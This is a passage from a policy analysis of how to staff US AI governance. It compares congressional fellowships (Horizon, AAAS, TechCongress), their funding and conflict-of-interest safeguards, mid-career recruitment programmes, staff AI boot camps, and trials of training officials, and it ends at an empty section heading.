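The Examiner's more serious suggestion concerned Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who had hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025, Banks introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Senators then added it to their version of the annual defense bill. While the fellow was there, Banks's office had also written letters with Senator Elizabeth Warren's office about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings with China.

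Banks's office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The Examiner showed only that the fellow and the bill came from the same office. Many national security conservatives want tight controls on chips for their own reasons, so Banks might well have introduced the bill without the fellow. Drafts, emails or an interview with a former aide could show what the fellow contributed. The article's quotation from Stretton repeats word for word what he told Politico in 2023, so it is not a new judgement on the export-control work.

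### Horizon's reply

Horizon defends itself by saying that it takes no policy positions and that hosts direct all of a fellow's work. Zwetsloot told Politico that Horizon doesn't send fellows to particular offices. He also said that it now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but he did not answer when asked what share of its money still came from Open Philanthropy. Levine said that even while Open Philanthropy was incubating the fellowship, it took no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows.

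Because fellows can choose their hosts, it is hard to believe that Horizon planted them in the Senate offices writing AI law. An ambitious AI specialist would want to work in those offices anyway. But Horizon selects the fellows and makes many of the introductions, so it can affect what kinds of advice those offices receive without telling anyone what to say.

A host office can limit a fellow's influence because its legislative director can reject the fellow's drafts, but this check is weaker when nobody else in the office understands the subject. Fellows' disagreements with one another are some evidence against the charge that Horizon enforces a party line. But each office usually has only one fellow, so a senator doesn't hear the cohort's range of opinion unless the senator's staff also ask other people.

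Zwetsloot's best argument may be that government offices need their own experts partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them. He made it to Politico, adding that he hoped fellowships such as Horizon's would one day be unnecessary. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026) reports that Meta spent $26 million and Google $16.5 million on lobbying on all subjects the previous year. An office without a fellow may get its technical explanations from these companies, as Moore did when he worked for Waxman. Even a fellow who may be biased could be better than that, because the fellow answers to the office.

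### When companies or advocates pay

Stretton's objection applies more directly to the AI cohort that AAAS created in 2023. Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35% of the cohort's funding. All five sell AI products or the chips that run them, so their financial interest in AI law was much clearer than Open Philanthropy's. The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI. He suggested it to the head of AAAS at a dinner in July, and by October six fellows were working in Senate offices. Two of the six had worked for large technology companies.

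AAAS didn't let the companies choose the fellows or their hosts. Stretton still objected, pointing out that most people would oppose large banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee. Mundie replied that good policy requires talking to the people who build the technology. But Congress can do that by calling them as witnesses, and everyone at a hearing knows whom a witness works for.

Advocacy groups also place fellows. Bitcoin Policy Institute's *BPI's Inaugural Cohort of Congressional Fellows* announced a bipartisan group that started in January 2026, while Congress was considering laws on digital assets. Like Horizon, the institute offers offices expertise they lack. Someone who accepts Horizon's fellows but objects to these should be able to explain the difference. Horizon could point out that it refuses to take policy positions and covers a broad subject. Those distinctions are reasonable,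 but they rely on outsiders trusting Horizon's account of its own motives, so Horizon needs safeguards that outsiders can check.

### Comparing the safeguards

A senator might ask a fellow to help draft a licensing bill when one of the largest donors to the fellow's programme owns shares in an AI company.

With disclosure, the senator's staff and the public would know about the donor. Skaggs asked for this, and it costs little. The Senate's reports on outside pay name the organisation that pays the fellow, but not necessarily the people who fund that organisation. Tax filings can also omit the original donors. Grantable, a grants database that uses these filings, shows that Horizon received $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both charities manage donor-advised funds, accounts from which donors recommend grants, and the filings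 don't identify whose accounts supplied the $10.9 million. Horizon could provide much of this missing information by publishing the original source of every large gift it can trace and the total value of those it can't.

Disclosure would not change what the fellow writes, but recusal would take her off the bill. If her donor cares about most of AI policy, Stretton's rule would exclude her from nearly all the work the office wanted her for. A narrower rule could keep fellows off investigations, contracts and amendments aimed at a former employer or a company in which a major donor has a stake. The fellow from OpenAI could then explain how safety tests work but not help decide whether to investigate OpenAI. She might still work on the general licensing bill, so her colleagues would need to know about the donor when they checked her draft.

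A programme can also screen for conflicts of interest before a placement starts. TechCongress makes fellows sign a statement that they have no disqualifying conflict, covering their past and planned work, board seats and sources of money, as well as the financial interests of a partner or dependants. It applied the same rule to agency placements in its 2024 *AI Security Fellowship*, which also required a federal background check. The statement does not cover the interests of the programme's donors.

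Pooling donations means no fellow owes her salary to a single donor. Pooling helps most when the donors want different things. The five companies in the AAAS pool competed with one another, but all had reasons to prefer rules that were easy for large technology firms to follow. Their 35% share could pay for about two of the six fellows.

A programme with varied donors is freer to risk offending any one of them. TechCongress started with money from the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, but by 2023 it was refusing corporate money and relying on foundations such as Knight and Ford. Packard Foundation's *TechCongress Foundation* records two grants of $450,000, in 2023 and 2026, and Hewlett Foundation's *TechCongress* records a two-year grant of $250,000 in 2024. Spread over their terms, the latest Packard grant and the Hewlett grant together provide about $260,000 a year, which would not cover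 the stipends of three senior fellows. A programme that relies on varied donors for its independence therefore needs many such grants, and raising them takes time.

Counting donors can also make the field look more varied than it is, because Horizon has funded other fellowships. It gave AAAS $150,000 for the first AI cohort, and Impala, another grants database, lists $240,000 from Horizon to TechCongress. A senator who took one fellow from each of the three programmes might still have staff funded partly by the same original donors.

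Public funding avoids reliance on private donors but can bring political direction. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs the Presidential Innovation Fellows, who work on technology inside federal agencies. GSA introduced the 2026 class as one that "advances Administration priorities". That is a proper aim for people who work under the president, but it would be a strange one for advisers to Congress, which is supposed to supervise the president's agencies.

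Congress could avoid both problems by paying for its own experts. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, broadly welcomes outside fellowships but asked Transformer why the legislature relies on the private sector for staff it could hire itself. He also told Bordelon that fellows tend to leave within a year or two, so Congress keeps losing what they learned. A permanent adviser could remember why the last bill failed. She might still have strong opinions or hope for a job at an AI company, but the public would pay her salary and the member she advises could dismiss her.

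Congress could further expand the Government Accountability Office's science and technology team, which has grown from 49 people to more than 100 since 2019. It could also revive its old technology assessment office, which would cost close to $100 million a year, according to an estimate that Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation gave Transformer. That office produced about 750 reports in its 23 years under a politically balanced board of legislators, which made it harder for one party or donor to control the advice. Hiring one adviser for each of the 535 members at Horizon's standard rate of pay and benefits would cost about $80 million. These advisers could answer a member's questions the same day, but would find it harder to produce a long study that both parties trusted.

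The main obstacle is political. Kosar says voters often think Congress already has too many staff, so few members want to argue for more. Congress could start much smaller, by keeping fellows who have already proved useful. Moore said in 2023 that two-thirds of TechCongress fellows wanted to stay in Congress but just under a third were able to. In a cohort of 15, about five would want to stay but be unable to. Keeping all five at TechCongress's senior rate would cost roughly $500,000 a year.

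## Recruiting experienced national security, legal and policy professionals

An experienced recruit can quickly take on some AI policy jobs that a new graduate would need years to prepare for. A serving officer or recent official may already hold a security clearance, which saves an office the months that a first Top Secret clearance usually takes. A clearance is of little use to a think tank that relies on public sources, but knowledge of government procedure is useful almost anywhere. Andrea Fiegl, a 2025 senior fellow at IAPS, had directed more than $250 million of government investments at USAID, the American aid agency, and worked on foreign policy for a Senate committee. Someone with that background is likely to know how an agency turns money from Congress into a working programme.

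Senior people also bring contacts, though these can lose their value. After the mass departures of 2025, the colleagues a former official relied on may have left too. US law also bars many senior officials from lobbying their old department for a year after they leave.

Experience may matter most in leadership roles. Nearly half of the AI safety vacancies in the June 2026 count had explicitly senior titles. Talos Network thinks people with ten or more years' experience could move straight into senior posts or found new organisations. The organisations that host its fellows suggested that a lack of such people was a major bottleneck in European AI governance. Recruiting people who can manage others also eases the shortage of supervisors, which more junior recruits would worsen.

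### Why experienced people stay where they are

Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton designed a three-day workshop, held in Berkeley in September 2026, for professionals considering a move into AI safety. According to their summary in *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, the main obstacles are unfamiliarity with the field, few contacts in it, and the financial and reputational risks of changing careers.

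Pay is the easiest of these to measure. The $24,000 that IAPS pays senior fellows is equivalent to roughly $104,000 a year, but only if they start another job immediately afterward. Horizon's senior level, at $190,000 or more, is closer to what a successful mid-career professional might already earn. Some research posts can pay more, such as the MATS Residency, which offers independent AI safety researchers $155,000 to $285,000 a year for six to 24 months, according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026). A security engineer who qualified for both kinds of post would have a financial reason to choose research over policy.

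Short contracts add to the risk. An American officer who resigns after 17 years gives up the pension she would have earned at 20, which no three-month fellowship can make up for. A well-paid one-year fellowship can also be risky. In 2024 TechCongress recruited technologists with at least seven years' experience or postgraduate study to help federal agencies carry out President Biden's executive order on AI. WISP's *The AI Safety Fellowship* lists a $190,000 stipend for twelve months, starting in August or September. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than halfway through the fellowship.

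Moving into AI governance can also mean a loss of rank. Before becoming a 2026 senior fellow at IAPS, Yvette Bourcicot was a principal deputy assistant secretary of the Army and led teams developing personnel policy for 1.4 million soldiers and civilians. The fellowship offers a mentor and a project but does not put fellows in charge of a department.

The field's reputation may deter people who hope to return to government. The Washington Examiner pointed out that Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programmes have ties to effective altruism through earlier work. Because the Pentagon has publicly attacked the movement, a defence official might hesitate to put a fellowship with such ties on her CV.

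Federal job cuts have lowered some of these barriers. At least three of the 15 senior fellows in the 2025 and 2026 IAPS cohorts had worked for USAID, which the Trump administration closed in 2025. Their biographies don't include their reasons for moving, but someone whose agency has closed no longer has a salary or rank there to give up.

### Programmes for people in mid-career

Talos Network launched its Policy Leaders Programme in 2026 for people with at least ten years' experience. According to *AI Policy Leaders Programme*, a listing on an effective altruism opportunities board, participants join an online bootcamp while keeping their full-time jobs, then attend a summit in Brussels. They can therefore find out whether they like the work before resigning. The programme also offers coaching and placements, and the listing gives the pay as €5,000 a month. Talos describes the first pilot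 as strong but doesn't say how many people participated or what jobs they took.

IAPS runs a senior stream alongside its ordinary fellowship. Fellows in both share a cohort, so a former official can learn about the technology from a computer scientist and explain government in return. IAPS also has an Applied Track, partly for people from government, operations or grantmaking who want to use their existing skills to gain AI policy experience. Past fellows have run workshops and helped assess grant applications. A few exceptional candidates can take part while keeping their jobs.

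Horizon's AI Rapid Response Fellowship is for people who need less training. fundsforNGOs' *Apply Now for AI Rapid Response Fellowship (US)* (2026) describes one-year, full-time posts in federal offices for experienced AI, cybersecurity and policy professionals. Ogar's *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (2026) links the call for applications to the security implications of the newest models. Applications closed on 22 July 2026. A fellow who started that November would have been in the post for at least six months before most of Horizon's 2027 fellows began their placements. Horizon also runs the AI Policy Leadership Network with the Foundation for American Innovation and the Center for a New American Security.

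Other programmes require much less time. The *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) takes about five hours a week from September 2026 to February 2027 and pays $5,000. Each fellow writes a memo on one problem with advanced AI, then tries to get decision-makers to act on it. FAS aims the fellowship at early- to mid-career people with little direct policy experience, so it suits an established biologist better than a former ambassador. FAS received 3,700 applications, which suggests many people will consider policy work if they don't have to leave their jobs first.

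The Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington security institute, runs a mostly part-time fellowship for national security professionals. MyCVCreator's *AI & National Security Convergence Fellowship* loosely defines mid-career applicants as those with at least ten years of experience. Fellows take online classes and meet in Washington for scenario exercises, where they can practise making decisions about AI with people from other agencies.

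Programs can also teach AI to specialists who have no plans to change fields. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026) introduced 26 nuclear security specialists, chosen from more than 100 applicants. Some brief generals on nuclear weapons policy, and others develop ways to verify arms agreements. Participants spend time with technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area and work through policy problems together. This approach avoids most of the barriers to moving, because participants keep their rank, pay and access to classified work, but it adds nobody to the offices that work on AI full time. The institute is accepting applications for a second cohort until 8 January 2027.

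Some general fellowships recruit experienced people too. GovAI welcomes professionals from adjacent fields to its Washington fellowship, and MATS has encouraged applications from policy professionals with backgrounds in areas such as cybersecurity, US-China relations and nuclear policy.

### A route for lawyers

Lawyers can move into the field through research. The Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, has offered summer research fellowships. Jonathan Iwry, a Harvard law graduate who has worked at a global law firm, held one before joining the 2026 IAPS cohort. He works on how AI challenges legal ideas such as agency, responsibility and control. IAPS listed him as an ordinary fellow, so this route doesn't guarantee a senior title.

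The Center for AI Safety's *AI and Society Fellowship* is another option for legal scholars. It offered $25,000 for twelve weeks in San Francisco in summer 2026. The fellowship gives academics time to turn their research towards AI, and professors can take part during their summer break without giving up a permanent post.

### Which skills transfer

Fabio Garcia, a US Marine Corps pilot in the 2026 IAPS cohort, has more than 800 flight hours and works on the safe adoption of autonomous aircraft. A pilot knows what a crew needs to see before trusting a machine, which should help in writing rules for testing military AI. Garcia has also built AI tools to help the armed forces decide more quickly what equipment they need. Civilian regulation would probably be less familiar, since companies selling chatbots to the public are outside the military chain of command.

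Calvin Duff, the British diplomat in the same cohort, reported on national security trials in Hong Kong and spent two years learning Cantonese and written Chinese. At GovAI he used those skills to study how Chinese online media discuss Western essays on advanced AI. Few technical researchers could have read the material. A diplomat like him might still need to learn how developers test their models before judging whether a proposed agreement was enforceable.

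Bourcicot, a lawyer, had less to learn about AI policy. She had helped write the Defense Department's first governance framework for AI-enabled weapons and had represented the United States in weapons talks at the United Nations. During her fellowship, she worked with The Future Society to help implement state AI safety laws and brought senior people together to develop ways of verifying what AI developers do. State law was new to her, but she had experience getting officials with different interests to agree.

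All three had worked with AI before they reached IAPS, including Duff, who had once built neural networks at a NASA research centre. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how a diplomat or officer with no technical background would do. They might also have moved into AI policy without the fellowship, only more slowly.

### Comparing the cost of senior and junior placements

Talos prices a 12-month senior placement at €50,000 and a six-month junior one at €20,000, or about €4,170 and €3,330 a month. A senior fellow therefore costs 25% more per month. The recent listing's €5,000 a month is €60,000 over a year, so the price may have risen or the placements may now be shorter. The gap between senior and junior fellows is much larger at Horizon, where senior pay starts at about 2.4 times the annual rate for a junior fellow.

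Senior recruits could be worth the extra money if they become useful sooner. Suppose a junior fellow needs four months to learn the job, while a senior one needs two, mainly to learn the technology. For €100,000, Talos could fund five junior placements with two useful months each, or two senior placements with ten each. The senior fellows would provide 20 useful months in total, and the juniors 10.

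Most of that advantage comes from the longer placement. If junior fellows also stayed for a year at the same monthly cost, €100,000 would pay for two and a half of them, who would also provide 20 useful months. Senior fellows would then be the better choice only if they achieved more per month. Talos thinks they might, because they can lead teams and use their existing networks, but it calls this untested. Comparing placements of equal length at similar hosts would test it fairly.

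A 25-year-old who stays in the field could work in it for 40 years, and a 50-year-old for perhaps 15. This favours recruiting juniors unless the most important decisions about AI will come within the next few years. Recruiting both seems sensible while the evidence is so limited. One senior and two junior placements would cost Talos €90,000, and if all three fellows worked at the same host, the senior fellow could supervise the others.

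### Assumptions from a previous career

Experience can also make people slower to question their old institution's assumptions. At least seven of the ten senior fellows in the 2026 IAPS cohort had worked for American or British defence, foreign affairs or security bodies. Someone from a defence ministry might treat AI mainly as a contest with China and overlook a chance to cooperate on preventing accidents. A former company lawyer might judge a safety rule mostly by what it costs to follow. These assumptions do more damage in a senior recruit, because she may lead junior staff who are reluctant to contradict her.

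Newer institutions may strengthen a national security view of AI. Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) introduced the Frontier Security Institute, led by a 23-year Navy veteran who had advised the defense secretary on China and technology security. The institute aims to connect defense and intelligence leaders with AI companies "to meet U.S. economic and national security needs". The Pentagon may listen to its staff when it would not listen to a civil liberties group. But the institute's mission gives them less reason to ask whether a military use of AI is wise for other countries, or for the people it might be used to watch.

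People's careers do not determine their views, though. Kevin Cutright, another 2026 IAPS senior fellow, served as an Army officer in Iraq and South Korea and taught philosophy at West Point. He now studies how AI in national security should usually support human judgement rather than replace it. People who have worked inside an institution may also know its weaknesses better than outside critics do.

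Conflict-of-interest statements do little to guard against habits of thought, since they cover only jobs and money. Programmes can do more by mixing backgrounds within a cohort and having a fellow from another field review each draft. Interviewers could also ask a former defence official to describe a time when her department was wrong about a new technology, and what its critics understood that she did not.

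## Teaching AI to serving legislators, staff and regulators

Programmes can also teach AI to people who already write or enforce the rules. Will Burns, for example, handles AI for Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. He helped draft the final report of the House's bipartisan AI task force, and in August 2026 he was working on bills to create a national framework for AI. He could put something useful from a course that month into a draft the following week, without anyone having to hire him, vet him or find him a host office.

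Teaching serving staff is also cheap. Stanford HAI's *Sponsor Post-Travel Disclosure Form* (2025) shows that Stanford University spent about $1,700 on travel, lodging and meals for a House committee aide who attended its AI boot camp. The $153,000 that Horizon can spend on one twelve-month placement would cover these expenses for about 90 aides, though not the cost of teaching them.

Serving staff have little time to study. Hardly any House members employ someone who works only on AI. Shinnola Alexander, who leads on AI for Representative Sara Jacobs, also covers energy, the environment, agriculture, transportation and infrastructure. Staff also leave, and an aide who took a course in August 2026 could be out of a job when the new Congress begins in January 2027. But many aides move to another congressional office and take what they learned with them. Eric Henshall worked for Representative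 Anna Eshoo for eight years before joining Representative Sam Liccardo's staff.

Serving officials also need refreshers as AI changes. *Learning as infrastructure* (Ballesteros, 2025) argues that governments must keep learning if they want to govern AI well.

### Three days at Stanford

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) has run a boot camp on AI for congressional staff every year since 2022. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists 15 sessions totalling 15.5 hours from 10 to 12 August, plus three evening talks and visits to a robotics centre and a national accelerator laboratory. The sessions range from data, chips and energy to health care, schools and the law, with one hour on AI governance and 90 minutes on national security. The camp won't make aides experts, but it will help them know whom to call when they have to judge a bill on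 a subject such as medical AI.

The boot camp is for mid- to senior-level staff, according to Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on AI* (2026). It doesn't accept congressional fellows, many of whom would leave within a year or two. Travel disclosures show that 24 staff attended in 2022, 32 in 2023 and 27 in 2024, according to LegiStorm's *Stanford's AI boot camp continues to welcome congressional staffers* (2024). The 2026 booklet lists 24 people, of whom 11 work for Democratic members, ten for Republican members or groups, and three for committees. With the 15 House staff on the 2025 list, the total is at least 122 places in five years. Congress has 535 members, so most offices have probably never sent anyone.

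The 2025 boot camp included a three-hour simulation in which staff acted as the National Security Council during a crisis involving AI. The 2026 agenda has no such exercise, which is a pity because the simulation let participants practise making decisions. Nine of the ten sessions on the first two days of the 2026 programme had the same titles as sessions in 2025. The speakers may well have updated their material, but someone who attended in 2025 would have had little reason to return.

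Other universities teach staff closer to their offices. Bloomberg Law's *AI Boot Camps Offer to Help Congress Navigate New Technology* (2024) reported that Johns Hopkins experts were meeting with about 50 congressional staffers in Washington that July. Princeton had held similar sessions for Congress and federal agencies in May and June.

### Evening classes and webinars

GovAI's free 60-hour evening programme takes congressional and executive branch staff at various levels of seniority. GovAI expects participants to want a career in technology or national security policy, so the course trains future specialists as well as people who already have authority. GovAI hasn't published how many people it admitted in autumn 2026 or who paid for the course.

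Partnership for Public Service's *AI Government Leadership Program* (2026) describes a four-month online course for senior federal managers and executives in state and local government. The course requires no technical knowledge. Microsoft and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, cover the cost.

State legislators are harder to reach because they work in 50 capitals. In late 2021, researchers at Purdue University and a nonpartisan AI think tank emailed all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators an invitation to a webinar on AI. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) describes the experiment, which randomly assigned each legislator one of six messages. Some messages told a story about AI, some gave expert information, and others only described the think tank. Compared with messages that only described the think tank, expert information raised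 engagement by 28% and stories by 34%. An organiser could reasonably open an invitation with a case from the legislator's own state. The experiment did not test what legislators learned from the webinar.

CIPIT, a technology law centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, runs a fellowship for policymakers, regulators and officials who manage government AI projects. The second cohort finished on 16 January 2026, according to CIPIT's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Fellowship Wrap up Ceremony* (2026). CIPIT says the fellowship has given both cohorts the knowledge and tools to deal with AI policy, but its announcement doesn't include the number of fellows, the hours they studied or the funder. Teaching regulators alongside people who manage AI projects seems sensible, since each group can tell the other which rules would be difficult to follow or enforce.

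### A 45-minute session for Brazilian mayors

Good evidence on whether short briefings change policy comes from outside AI. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, studied 1,818 Brazilian mayors at a 2016 convention. They invited a random 881 to a 45-minute session, where a presenter explained that tax reminder letters had increased payment in earlier trials and gave the mayors a printed summary to take home.

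About 38% of the invited mayors attended. Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality was sending such letters. In the control group, 32% were. Attending the session raised the chance of sending them by 10 percentage points. Since most invited mayors did not attend, this is about four extra municipalities for every 100 invitations, or 33 in all.

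This is a large effect for such a short session, but the evidence the mayors heard may not have caused all of it. Some may just have learned that the letters existed, or might have followed a recommendation with no research behind it. The session had no effect on another tax policy, financial incentives for paying, so it probably didn't just make mayors keener to collect tax.

In a separate experiment with 764 municipal officials, Hjort and colleagues found that they would give up lottery tickets worth about $36 on average to see the results of a study on early childhood programmes. Learning the results changed the officials' beliefs on average, but about a quarter did not change theirs at all.

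Reminder letters are unusually easy to adopt because they cost little, researchers had tested them several times, and a mayor has considerable power to introduce them. A congressional aide cannot introduce a licensing system for AI developers, and nobody has run a trial of one. The Brazilian result applies better to small administrative choices, such as whether an agency should ask for a model's safety test results before buying the model.

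Aides can influence policy by briefing the legislators they work for. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) uses field experiments to show how staff briefings and cues from colleagues help legislators take positions. If legislators copy one another, teaching one aide about AI could affect several votes.

### Econometrics for Pakistani officials

A longer course can teach officials to judge evidence for themselves. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen tested one at an academy for elite civil servants in Pakistan (*Training Policymakers in Econometrics*, 2021). The participants, whom the paper calls deputy ministers, were career officials who had just entered service through a competitive exam. Of the 213 officials in the cohort, 190 took part.

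Each official chose between a self-help book and *Mastering 'Metrics*, an introduction to working out cause and effect from data. A lottery weighted towards their choice decided which book they received, and the analysis controlled for that choice. Both groups wrote two 1,500-word essays, watched a lecture by their book's author and discussed how to use its ideas at work. The workshop counted for 5% of the academy's graduation requirements, and the best essays won vouchers worth up to $150.

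About six months after the lottery, the officials were asked to choose between deworming schoolchildren and building school computer labs. The researchers suggested the labs, then showed everyone the results of a long-running trial in which deworming had raised later hourly earnings by 13%. Among officials trained in econometrics, the share choosing deworming rose from 40% to 80%. There was no such shift among the officials who had read the self-help book. The trained group was also willing to spend four times as much public money on a randomised trial, and half as much on correlational data.

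Those were answers to researchers' questions, which may differ from what officials do at work. Mehmood, Chen and Naseer (2023), in slides on the same project, reported what the officials did in their jobs a year after training. Trained officials were twice as likely to recommend funding for policies backed by a randomised trial, and recommended three times as much money for them. The researchers had also begun a trial with 230 tax officers but had not yet analysed the results.

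These results and the history of Nunn-Lugar both support teaching officials how to test claims about AI. An official could learn to ask, for example, whether a company tested the version it released and whether anyone outside the company repeated the test. But the Pakistani workshop was compulsory, graded and relevant to participants' next postings. An aide who volunteers for an evening class has much less reason to finish the reading, though GovAI's memo and oral exam give participants some incentive. AI policy also has few randomised trials for a trained official to respond to, so training might mostly make her more doubtful of confident claims.

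### Whether anyone has tested an AI course

Researchers have tested at least one AI course for officials in a randomised trial. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024), in *AI Education as State Capacity*, randomly assigned elite Pakistani officials to workshops on AI. The workshops made them more willing to adopt AI and affected their decisions about funding for digital services. Citizens also rated the trained officials' efforts more highly, especially in land disputes. The researchers separately assigned some officials to training in "AI fairness activism", which made them less willing to adopt AI and lowered both the funding and the citizens' ratings.

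The same researchers had registered a simpler plan in 2021. *Training Policymakers in AI* (Chen, Mehmood and Naseer, 2021) describes a plan to divide 300 deputy ministers into three groups of 100. One group would learn about AI's benefits, another would learn about its dangers, and the third would receive no training.

The 2024 trial measured whether officials adopted and funded AI, not whether they became better at writing rules for AI companies. No published trial of any course seems to have tested that skill, so the evidence for the boot camps and evening classes for American staff consists of attendance figures and participants' opinions.

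A larger trial suggests that courses should focus on participants' own jobs. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) studied 1,559 Pakistani judges. Some received an AI assistant and training in using it for court work, while others received the same assistant and a general course on technology and law. The judges with tailored training used the assistant four times as much. The assistant and tailored training together raised the number of cases resolved by about 6% in a district with a typical share of trained judges, and appeals fell slightly. These judges were learning to use AI, which is easier to measure than learning to govern it. Still, an aide who works on spending bills might gain more from an hour on what a government AI testing office costs than from a general lecture on regulation.

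Organisers could test their courses without turning anyone away permanently by placing randomly chosen applicants on a waiting list and comparing them with participants. The British government's Evaluation Task Force did this in 2025 for a course that prepares civil servants to teach evaluation methods, as described in its *Evaluation Academy Final Evaluation Report*. An AI course could ask both groups to find the weaknesses in a draft bill, and experts could mark the answers without knowing who had taken the course. Stanford's groups are small, so it would need to pool results from several years or join with other universities.

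### When the teacher wants something

A company or campaign group that teaches lawmakers about AI may also be lobbying them. Stanford's 2026 programme listed Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, as a speaker at a dinner on "U.S.-led innovation". The staff due to attend the boot camp included a lawyer for the House select committee on China. Nvidia has a lot to gain from how Congress handles exports of advanced chips to China.

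Some speakers have both academic and commercial roles. John Hennessy, who was due to give one of the closing talks, is a former president of Stanford and chairs Alphabet, Google's parent company. The booklet lists both roles, so readers can take them into account.

The Pakistani AI trial gives this objection some support. General workshops on AI and training in AI fairness pushed officials' spending in opposite directions, so a sponsor could influence budgets by choosing which subjects to teach. The Partnership for Public Service course creates this risk because it is for people who run government offices, and Microsoft and Google sell AI to government. Aaj News' *IT ministry, Ignite, Alibaba Cloud train public sector leaders in AI adoption* describes a similar arrangement in Pakistan. The lessons covered data sovereignty, a country's control over its own data, and Alibaba Cloud sells services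 that store such data.

Advocacy groups also teach legislators and their staff. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, invited congressional staff to six two-hour sessions on Thursday evenings in June and July 2026. Its *Congressional Fellowship in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* describes a programme that explores the subject "through a market-oriented lens", including the dangers of government picking winners. In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI briefs members of Parliament on extreme risks from AI and asks them to support binding rules for the most powerful systems. That request makes the briefings a form of lobbying, but members can also see from it what the group wants.

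Organisers respond partly by pointing to ethics rules. R Street Institute says it designed its course to conform to House and Senate ethics rules, and Stanford HAI says it complies diligently with them. The House requires trip sponsors to disclose what they spent on each traveller. Stanford's 2025 form also came with a participant list and a syllabus, so outsiders can see that OpenAI's chief financial officer and Google's head of AI policy were on the programme. The form lists Stanford as the payer, but not the donors who funded the boot camp.

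Russell Wald, then policy director of the Stanford institute, said his division took no corporate funding, according to Best of AI's *Stanford University just schooled Congress on AI*, a summary of a news report on the 2023 boot camp. The summary names the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation as the main funder. Avoiding corporate funding answers the objection about money better than the one about speakers, since a company can benefit from having a speaker on the programme without paying for it.

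Excluding companies altogether would deprive staff of people who know how the newest systems work. Stanford also invites critics of the industry, such as Deborah Raji, who argued in 2023 that licensing would protect the leading AI firms. She was one of three speakers on governance in 2026, but she and Huang were to speak on different days. Putting a company executive and an informed critic in the same session would let staff hear the critic's reply while they still remembered the executive's claim. R Street's sessions are off the record, which may help aides ask basic questions but makes it hard for anyone else to check what they were told. Publishing the slides would let others check some of the content while preserving most of the privacy.

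### The Office of Technology Assessment

Until 1995 Congress had its own technical advisers in the Office of Technology Assessment, which studied subjects from acid rain to the accuracy of polygraph tests. Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House, closed it as part of the Republicans' "Contract with America", according to Max Moran, who in September 2026 called for its return.

An in-house office avoids some of the limits of a course. An aide can phone an expert when a bill arrives instead of trying to remember a lecture from two years ago, and the expert's knowledge remains available after the aide leaves. The office would also give Congress an alternative to industry advice. Moran reports that six of the largest technology companies together employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, which would be about 357 people.

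Nothing has fully replaced the office, though the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service do some similar work. Moran, who writes for the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, blames the closure on conservative hostility to independent advice. Conservatives might dispute that history. The bill reported in November to revive the office has support from both parties.

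A new office would have to work faster than the old one did on its long studies. An assessment of AI agents that took two years would describe systems that few people still used. The office could publish short updates between its larger reports, as long as its board didn't have to approve every one. It would also have to recruit analysts who understand both AI and government, and employers already struggle to find such people. Those analysts could then teach congressional staff without an outside sponsor.

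## Keeping the workforce politically balanced

An AI policy pipeline that supplies mainly one party loses much of its influence when that party loses an election. In November 2026, Democrats won at least 258 of 435 House seats, the largest majority since 1992, according to PBS News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (2026). They also won the Senate, with at least 51 of 100 seats, according to Scripps News' *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (2026).

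In January 2027 Democrats will therefore take over the hiring of most committee staff, who supply much of the technical knowledge in Congress. House rules require fair treatment of the minority party in these appointments. In practice the minority gets at least a third of the staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Funding* (2025). On a committee with 60 staff, Republicans would go from about 40 posts to 20, and Democrats would have 20 more to fill.

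The new chairs can start hiring straight away because committees get interim money from 3 January. The House usually settles their full budgets in March or April. Horizon's 2027 fellows won't begin their placements until the summer, so they will miss the first round of hiring. Democrats who already know about AI and are ready to move have a much better chance of being hired then.

Turnover may be lower in the Senate. In 2003, when the chamber was about as evenly divided, the parties agreed to share committee staff in proportion to their seats. If the old and new Senates both did this, the Republican share of committee staff would fall only from 53% to 49%. But Democrats would choose the chairs, who decide which bills get a hearing.

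Republican expertise will remain important after January, because Democrats can't pass an AI law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a party with 51 seats must win over nine senators from the other side. President Trump can also veto a bill. Representative Moran, the Texas Republican who is hiring an AI fellow, told Irwin that he was looking at a bill floated by two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer. Their bill combines parts of Moran's own incident-reporting bill with parts of the Kill Switch Act, which he co-sponsored. That act would make leading AI companies keep the ability to shut down their models. Moran will need someone he trusts to tell him what the Democratic version changes.

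A Republican committee aide who has spent two years learning about AI could lose her job in January and leave for a lobbying firm, just when members like Moran need advice. A programme could offer such aides a grant for a few months while they look for a post in a member's office or at a think tank. It should offer Democratic aides the same grant when their party next loses.

### What surveys and donation records show

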